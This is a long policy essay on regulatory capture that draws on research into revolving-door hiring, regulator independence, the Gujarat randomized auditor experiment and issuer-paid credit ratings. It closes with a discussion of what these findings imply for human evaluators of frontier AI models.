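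Returning a routine check to a company after a trial period is a sensible way to restore trust, and the FAA said the partial return would free inspectors to watch the production line. But data on how well Boeing builds aircraft cannot show whether its employees check them strictly. The alternating weeks offered a rare chance to find out, because Boeing and the FAA were checking similar aircraft from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had found fewer faults than the FAA's, that would have been a warning even if overall quality was good.

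### Do stronger laws make regulators more independent?

Single cases cannot show how much a regulator's legal protections usually matter. Hanretty and Koop have the broadest evidence, drawn from the careers of 321 heads of 87 European agencies. In their model, strengthening an agency's legal protections by one standard deviation, a typical difference between agencies, raised their measure of its actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar rise in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, had about twice the effect. They calculate that Greece's financial regulator could match the independence of Germany's only if the rule of law in Greece became as strong as in Norway and the agency also gained some of the strongest legal protections in the sample.

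Even the modest effect of formal independence is uncertain. Hanretty and Koop found a correlation of only 0.03 between formal and actual independence, and a link appeared only after they accounted for differences between countries such as the rule of law. One possible reason is that countries where politicians are more likely to interfere write stronger protections into their statutes. The result also weakened when they counted an agency head's departure as political up to nine or twelve months after a change of government, instead of six.

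Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied a smaller set of agencies, looking for combinations of conditions that went with independence in practice. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient. Agencies tended to be more independent in practice if they were older, belonged to networks of European regulators and worked in countries where many political actors could block a decision. Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age, so its role is in dispute. The benefit of networks is plausible, since a regulator with foreign colleagues has a source of expertise and esteem besides the industry.

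Actual independence is also only a means to better regulation. A study of national competition authorities, described in LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015), found that formal independence had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. Both outcomes depend on much besides competition policy, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, legal protection has only a weak effect on its own. Its main advantage is that a parliament can enact it, while nobody knows how to strengthen a country's rule of law by statute.

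### Insulation and accountability

Legal protections insulate regulators from politicians, so they help against industry only when it works through politicians, as it often does. The senator who threatened the NRC's budget and the members of Congress from the Gulf who wanted quicker drilling permits could influence regulators in ways that no utility or oil company could on its own. A regulator can resist such pressure more easily if its funding is secure and nobody can dismiss its commissioners for an unwelcome decision.

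The same protections make a regulator harder to correct. If commissioners come to share the industry's assumptions, a newly elected government that promised stricter rules may have to wait years for their fixed terms to end. Voters cannot remove commissioners directly, and without political control they cannot do so through the government either. Which danger is greater depends on whether the regulator or the government is closer to the industry at the time, and a statute has to work in both situations.

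Supporters of political control also see practical benefits. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's, and extended White House cost-benefit review to their rules. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, an essay from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that this may improve decisions because independent agencies have often done less rigorous economic analysis. The essay also argues that real independence makes regulation more predictable. Another AEI essay, *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, warns that White House review ties rules more closely to changing political priorities.

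### The NRC and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The NRC is an example of how stronger political control can restore some of a safety regulator's old promotional purpose. In 2024, fifty years after the split, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to make the NRC revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. The statement adopted in January 2025 includes "enabling" the deployment of nuclear technology.

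In May 2025 President Trump went much further. In an executive order, he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to overhaul its rules within 18 months, set firm deadlines for licences, make inspections less burdensome and cut staff outside reactor licensing. More than 25 sets of new rules followed. In June Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The administration is having new reactors tested at Department of Energy and Pentagon sites before the NRC reviews them, though a commercial plant will still need an NRC licence.

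Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing, but they warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency down and make the public lose confidence in it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who also supports nuclear power, said that Hanson's dismissal risked undermining public support. There is no evidence that a company asked for the dismissal, and none would have needed to, because the government already wanted what much of the industry wanted.

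On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made such dismissals much easier to defend. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it overruled that decision by six votes to three, holding that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of such agencies (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must control it.

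Roberts defended the result as democratic because it keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Justice Elena Kagan, objecting to an interim order in the same case the previous September, had warned that the president could now extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence" (BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Roberts's argument is strongest when voters notice what a regulator does. Few people choose a president based on his policy on reactor instruments, but the companies affected follow such decisions closely, as Stigler's theory would suggest.

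The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate ruling the same day, finding that the administration had failed to let a Fed governor answer the accusations against her (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Safety regulators are unlikely to be treated the same way. The Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission through emergency rulings, as the ABA Journal noted, and the NRC's commissioners have legal protection against dismissal much like that of the FTC's. The FTC ruling changes little for CAISI, which sits inside the Commerce Department and never had such protection.

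American lawmakers can still separate safety regulation from industry promotion, restrict the jobs that officials take and require agencies to publish their reasons. But they can no longer count on being able to protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal if it issues licences and fines. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, which seems to leave room for a body that investigates and reports to Congress but has no enforcement powers.

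## What does moving between regulator and industry do to regulators' decisions?

Laws that restrict the jobs officials may take after leaving an agency assume that the prospect of an industry job makes them lenient. Researchers have tested this by comparing officials' decisions with their later careers. Some officials did favour the firms that later hired them, but in some studies the people who left for industry had been tougher or more accurate than the colleagues who stayed.

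### Three ways a job can influence a decision

An official who hopes to work in the industry may go easy on firms that could hire her. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job can influence officials without such an agreement, because they can see how firms treated their predecessors. If this effect is strong, officials who leave for industry should have been more lenient than their colleagues, especially toward the firms that hired them and when firms were recruiting.

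The hope of an industry job can also make an official stricter. If firms hire former officials for their skill, an ambitious official has a reason to master the rules and visibly win difficult cases. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant both published models of this in 1995. In Che's model, a regulator can build either technical expertise or useful contacts, so the result depends on which firms pay for. If they pay for expertise, officials who leave for industry should have done better or tougher work than those who stayed.

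An official's previous job may also affect her decisions, whatever she hopes to do next. Someone from the industry may know where firms hide problems, but she may also trust her old colleagues too much. She should be better at catching faults everywhere because of what she knows, but worse at catching them where she has old ties because of loyalty. That loyalty should fade as she settles into the new job.

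*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) is the usual starting point for this research. It reviews theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities, and treats the revolving door as one form of influence alongside lobbying with information and outright pressure. Most studies that track individual officials from their decisions to their next jobs came later.

One earlier study, *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), did separate past industry jobs from hoped-for ones. Among Australian nursing-home inspectors, it found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, while those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathise with struggling homes.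 It is uncertain whether hoping for a job causes these attitudes, since an inspector who already likes the industry is more likely to want to work in it.

### Officials who were tougher before they left

The SEC sues companies that misstate their accounts, and many of its trial lawyers later join the private law firms that defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and 58% were still at the SEC.

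Because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, winning was a poor measure of a lawyer's effort. The researchers instead looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who left for law firms had collected more in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC showed a clearer pattern, having been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for this kind of work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had collected 28% more in damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Firms that defend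 clients against the SEC have good reason to hire lawyers whom defendants feared.

On some measures, SEC lawyers who later joined these specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, the firm may have valued contacts more than courtroom skill.

The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a company avoid being charged. The researchers looked for indirect evidence of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would be harder to drop, so any favouritism would have to show up in the charges. They found no difference. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that current and former SEC staff had been in contact long before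 cases reached litigation. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (2015), by the accounting scholar Rachel Hayes, also examines how well the study measured lawyers' incentives and the strictness of oversight.

Banking regulation shows a similar pattern. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators, in a sample that PBS put at more than 35,000 people. More people both joined and left the agencies when enforcement was intense. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was slack. The researchers suggest that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when the rules are strictly enforced.

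This is weaker evidence than the SEC study because it compares the number of people moving with the number of enforcement actions in each state, and does not show what any individual regulator decided. A bank in trouble with its supervisors might also want to hire a former official for her contacts.

### Favours for a particular employer

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but like regulators they judge firms that may later employ them. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans and similar assets between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

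Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78%, or 5.5 percentage points, more likely to join one of these banks.

Able analysts may simply get more job offers, so Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a job made the same analyst work harder. One test used sudden changes in investment banks' demand for staff, and another used the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. Both suggested that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved an analyst's accuracy by 38–44%.

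Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects in general, but rating one bank's deals optimistically made that bank more likely to hire her. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found the same kind of favouritism among analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. Judged against other agencies' ratings, the ratings these analysts gave their future employers before changing jobs were inflated, but there was no evidence of this for the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

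The two studies are more consistent than their main findings suggest, because an analyst can do careful work on most firms and still favour the one she wants to join.

Kempf's result is also limited because she measured analysts' accuracy against that of their colleagues, which cannot reveal errors they all made. This matters because ratings of mortgage securities from the years she studied proved disastrously wrong in the financial crisis.

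### What patent examiners did for their next employers

Some of the best evidence on favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. At 2024 pay rates, an examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

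Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers. Examiners' approval rates were 12.6–17.6% higher (about 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) for firms that later hired them.

The researchers describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

y = θx + η + ε

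Here y is how much patent protection the examiner gives a firm, and x is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms, η and ε, make up what she thinks the firm deserves. η may be connected with her wish to work there, and ε is not. Capture means θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job leads her to grant more protection than she otherwise would.

η makes θ hard to estimate. An examiner might happen to receive several excellent applications from one firm, approve them, and decide that the firm would be a good place to work. The examiner would then have approved a large share of a future employer's applications even if θ were zero.

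Several facts make this explanation unlikely. The office distributes applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a favourite firm. The extra approvals remained when the researchers compared decisions by the same examiner and allowed for differences between law firms. Examiners also approved 6.2–11% more applications from other firms in the same postal district as their next employer, which had not hired them but might have.

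Examiners favoured their future employers more when jobs were plentiful, by an average of 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 in strong years. Departing examiners also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference, so simple local loyalty is a poor explanation.

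Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, a common measure of quality. If those firms had simply sent better applications, their patents should have received more citations. Examiners also asked for less narrowing of these firms' claims. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, which limits what the claim covers. For future employers, examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer.

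As with Kempf's analysts, the examiners who left were not worse at their jobs overall. The patents they granted received roughly 6–9% more citations than those granted by colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not show explicit deals, since an examiner who simply avoids annoying a possible future employer would produce the same results.

### What hiring records show on their own

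Researchers often know where officials went to work next but not whether their decisions changed before they left. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad studied reviewers of cancer and blood drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of 55 reviewers, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. This shows that opportunities to work for industry were common, but not whether those 15 reviewers were easier on drug companies than the other 40.

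According to the same review, companies can reward people without employing them. Of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 received payments from drug companies. A rule that covers only later employment would miss many such payments.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied what financial firms gained from hiring former regulators. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors may have valued either the new hire's expertise or their influence.

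Measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, especially one from an agency that monitors risk directly. Shive and Forster also found little evidence that regulators had gone easier on the firms. Both findings favour the explanation that firms hire former regulators for their expertise, although a firm may hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful.

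Incerti (2025) argues in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* that agencies can also benefit from the revolving door. The study covers Japan, where retiring officials are placed in industry through a practice called *amakudari*.

### Loyalties from a previous job

There is less evidence on officials who come from industry. In a smaller set of 195 observations, each pairing a lawyer with a case, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had worked for private law firms and those who had not.

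The SEC's accountants review companies' financial statements, and many used to work for the large firms that audit those statements. Research on these accountants found that a former Deloitte employee was less likely to detect an error if Deloitte had audited the statements, even though the accountants had no money at stake and no continuing relationship with the auditor. One of the researchers discusses the findings in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*

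The two results can both be true, because the lawyers' study tested whether people from private practice were more lenient in general, while the accountants' study tested for leniency where a former employer's work was in question. In utility regulation the effect may be broader. In *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023), a researcher named Heern told the Los Angeles Times that past utility work can give a commissioner useful expertise, but that studies find former utility and fossil-fuel employees tend to make more decisions that benefit the industry.

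Among the SEC's accountants, the bias faded over several years as they took on the agency's norms. This fits the Dutch finding that industry experience matters less among supervisors who identify strongly with their own profession. The SEC result also suggests that a regulator is most exposed to this bias when many of its staff have recently come from industry.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing decisions about a likely employer with decisions about the industry as a whole. Patent examiners and credit analysts favoured particular firms but did good work elsewhere. An average of all an official's decisions can therefore show high standards while hiding the few decisions that mattered most to her career.

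Employers also want different things from the officials they hire. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains from hiring a feared litigator, and its clients need its services more when the SEC is active, whereas a company seeking a high credit rating gains directly from a generous analyst. Evidence that ambition makes prosecutors tougher is therefore of little use for predicting how officials behave when their future employers are the firms they judge.

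Selection is harder to rule out. Talented lawyers may both win larger penalties and receive more job offers, even if the prospect of leaving never changed how hard they worked. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience. They point out that if talent explained the result, the best lawyers should have been tough whichever firm they joined, but only those who joined specialist firms stood out. They also argue that the distinction between talent and effort may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tougher enforcement either way. It does matter for predicting the effect of a ban, which could make talented people less likely to join or make those who do join work less hard.

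Another problem is that most studies compare people who left with people who stayed. Someone who stayed may also have hoped for an industry job and softened her decisions, even if she never got an offer. If everyone at an agency softened their decisions a little, the comparison would show no difference.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) partly avoids this problem by looking for signs that officials wanted to stay free to move to industry, whether or not they left. Federal employees face limits on their later jobs only if they earn more than a certain salary. In payroll records covering 22 million employees, the researchers found unusually many salaries just below that threshold, apparently because some officials gave up pay to avoid the limits.

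The pattern was strongest in agencies with broad powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries. Regulators who responded to the threshold also issued fewer rules, and those rules cost companies less to follow. Fewer and cheaper rules may sometimes be better, so this is clearer evidence of leniency than of harm to the public.

### Do cooling-off rules work?

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving a post during which a person may not take certain jobs or work on certain matters. American states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) could compare states before and after adoption, using electricity prices from 1960 to 1996, which state commissions regulate. The laws covered public officials generally, so legislators probably did not pass them in response to electricity prices.

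On average across the years after adoption, the laws had no significant effect on prices. Prices for industrial customers were 5–9% lower in the first four years, but the difference then disappeared. Household and commercial prices did not change significantly in any year. The temporary effect on industrial prices may be overstated, because these prices were already an estimated 3–4% lower in the five years before the laws took effect, though that gap was not statistically significant.

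Law and Long suggest that commissions eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs, and that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Electricity prices are an imperfect test for safety regulation, because nothing forces an inspector to become lenient again after a few years the way rising costs force a commission to raise prices.

The laws also seem to have affected who served and for how long. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners barred by law from later working on their former cases had served about three years less (the average tenure was 6.6 years) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. In an earlier paper, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), Law and Long found that commissioners in states with these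 laws had less expertise. The sample is small, and states with strict laws may differ in other ways. Still, an agency that loses experienced people sooner will probably depend more on the industry for information.

Similar drawbacks appear in politics. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states restricted what legislators could do once they left office.

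Banking regulators already struggle to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues reach a more optimistic estimate. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, their model predicts that tighter restrictions would reduce the public sector's labour supply by only 0.14%. It also predicts that removing all restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3% and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. The 0.14% figure covers the whole public sector, though, so a small overall loss could still include many of the few specialists whom an agency cannot easily replace.

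The details of a rule also affect how easily people get around it. A 2007 law barred congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff salaries then shifted below that threshold.

Other rules don't cover behind-the-scenes advice, the most valuable service a former official can offer. After Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the agency on behalf of its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise the firm.

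Many researchers prefer narrow restrictions to general bans. Kempf suggests that barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated would do less damage to their incentive to work hard than a general ban. De Chiara and Schwarz also favour conditional limits in most cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should vary with the agency and the new job. By contrast, Sheila Bair, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators joining institutions they regulated.

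A narrow ban on joining the company an official inspected most recently would stop the most obvious exchange of favours, but it could miss others. In the patent study, examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. An official with three possible employers would still have reason to please the two she could join.

### Which findings could carry over to AI?

None of these studies covers AI evaluators. Few people have expertise in testing the most capable models, and companies pay them very highly, often partly in company shares or options.

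Favouritism towards likely employers is the finding most likely to apply to AI regulation. A patent examiner deals with many law firms and can be lenient to a few without changing the system much. A regulator who specialises in frontier models judges only a handful of companies, which are also the obvious places for her to work next, so favouring likely employers would mean favouring most of the industry. Patent examiners' favouritism was also about twice as strong when jobs were plentiful, which is a concern in AI because companies compete hard for a small number of experts.

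The patent office is also an extreme case because examiners make most decisions alone, and their supervisors usually approve them with little scrutiny. If several people with different career plans write an AI evaluation and check each other's conclusions, any one person's career hopes will affect it less.

Ambition may still make AI evaluators better at some parts of the job. A company that wants to hire security researchers will be impressed by an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in its model, but it is less likely to reward her for publicly recommending that it delay the release. The result that ambition improves work may therefore apply to finding problems but not to judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

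Kempf's findings also depended on feedback that AI evaluation often lacks. Moody's kept correcting its ratings, so employers could see which analysts had been accurate. It is much harder to tell later whether an evaluator was right to call a model low-risk, especially if the harm she assessed was rare. An evaluator who can't show that she was accurate has less to gain from being right and can more safely please a future employer.

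Cooling-off rules could deter more recruits in AI than in the average government job. A year away from frontier work would mean giving up a great deal of pay, and skills could become outdated in such a fast-moving field. Some of the best candidates would probably refuse these terms. But the same high pay also makes regulators more tempted to favor a future employer, so the evidence does not settle how long a restriction should last.

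Equity is the hardest feature to judge because these studies do not measure its effect. It adds to the attraction of a future job, but it can also affect an evaluator who does not intend to go back. The SEC's accountants missed more errors in their old firms' work even though they had no financial stake in those firms, while an evaluator who still holds shares in her former AI company would have one. Rules about future jobs do not address this because she already owns the shares when she starts.

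## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector?

A company that hires and pays its own inspector can replace her with a more agreeable one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of these plants chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

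As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed firms that filed false reports to be stripped of their certification. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

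Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. In 2009 and 2010, they applied it to a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

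The other plants went on choosing their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges tested a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution. The difference between the two systems was clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys.

| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
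|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the soot and dust limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

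Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that kept the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

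Honest auditing reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on the reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over.

### Which parts of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

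The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system but not at the others. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. Re-checks also seem to have helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked at a plant outside the new system became more accurate at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Extra income alone probably didn't make auditors honest, because audit firms working under both systems had the same extra money whichever plant they were auditing.

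This evidence does not separate the effect of central payment from that of random assignment, which matters for judging Gujarat's own reform. In 2012 the board's leaders approved random allocation, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, and they introduced the changes in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors and that plants are again paying for audits, but at a fixed fee. Plants can therefore no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the price. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

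### When does it pay to shade a report?

The reasoning behind the package can be put into a simple model. An auditor who cares only about money will shade a report when

V > p × F

where V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty for getting caught.

Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth $30,000, and losing her certification would cost her $400,000. If the regulator catches 2% of false reports, the expected penalty for filing one is $8,000, so she would make more money by filing a false report. If someone re-checks 20% of reports and spots 80% of the false ones among them, her chance of getting caught rises to 16% and the expected penalty to $64,000, which is more than the client is worth.

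| Arrangement | Gain from shading | Expected penalty | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, few checks | $30,000 | $8,000 | Shade |
| Company chooses, regular re-checks | $30,000 | $64,000 | Report honestly |
| Company chooses, regular re-checks, and a lenient reputation wins two more clients | $90,000 | $64,000 | Shade |
| Random assignment, few checks | $0 | $8,000 | Report honestly |
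| Random assignment, regular re-checks | $0 | $64,000 | Report honestly |

The third row shows why re-checks alone may not be enough. When companies choose their auditors, a lenient auditor attracts other clients too, so the gain from leniency can exceed the penalty. Random assignment removes that gain because companies can't hire an auditor for being lenient.

Random assignment can still fail when there are few checks. If the auditor's expected penalty is only $8,000, the company could still offer a bribe, and any bribe above that amount would be worth taking. The auditor could also save money by inventing the readings. If proper tests cost $20,000, skipping them is profitable when the expected penalty is $8,000 but not when it is $64,000. Duflo and colleagues give similar reasons for thinking the parts of their package depended on each other, and add that the fixed fee had to be high enough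 to cover the cost of testing.

In this model, even a very large penalty F has little effect when the chance p of detecting a false report is close to zero, as it is when an inspector estimates the risk of a rare accident.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They first sold their ratings to investors, but by the 1970s the three main agencies were charging the borrowers who issued the bonds instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) mentions two possible reasons: photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying for them, and issuers increasingly needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated financial institutions.

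Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, then rose until the difference disappeared. Because the study compares two ratings of the same bond, general changes in the bond market cannot explain the rise.

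S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. That was enough to cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year for a typical issuer at the time. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same period. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became better at predicting defaults than those of agencies that investors paid, and the firms they rated more optimistically tended to earn higher profits later. On this view, companies share more private information with agencies they hire, and the ratings rose because the agencies had learned good news.

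Both explanations may be partly right. Better information could explain the whole pattern only if the companies with the most to gain from a higher rating also had the most good news to share, which seems unlikely. But the second study supports Tai's point that keeping companies at a distance also deprives a regulator of information.

### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

In the years before the financial crisis, the credit rating agencies' most profitable customers were the banks that bundled mortgages into securities. Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). Many of those ratings collapsed soon afterwards. The Center for Public Integrity's *Yielding to Wall Street, raters ‘drink the Kool-Aid’* reported that Senate investigators later found internal documents describing the raters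 as "beholden" to investment banks.

The ratings could have been wrong without dishonesty or pressure, because almost everyone underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang tested for bias by comparing two teams inside one agency, the same approach as the comparison of federal and state bank supervisors. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts that a bank sells in slices, some much safer than others. The agency's ratings team dealt with the banks and issued the first rating. A surveillance team, which had less contact with clients, then monitored the CDO using the same model.

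Griffin and Tang compared the assumptions that the ratings team and the surveillance team made for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. Within six months of the first rating, the surveillance team assumed that the underlying debts were more likely to default together than the ratings team had assumed. It also rated those debts worse in 37% of cases and better in only 10%. The more the surveillance team raised the default correlation, the more the agency later downgraded the CDO's safest slices. The gap between the teams was large before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007.

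Issuers paid for both teams' work, so the difference cannot come from who paid and more likely comes from who had to win and keep the banks' business. The surveillance team was in effect re-checking the agency's ratings, but the agency did little with the results. Using the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one top-rated slice that failed the agency's own test for that rating, and the agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the first surveillance report.

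Issuer payment was only one of the reasons ratings failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, listed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings alongside faulty computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and a lack of public oversight. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators distorted ratings more than issuers did, by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

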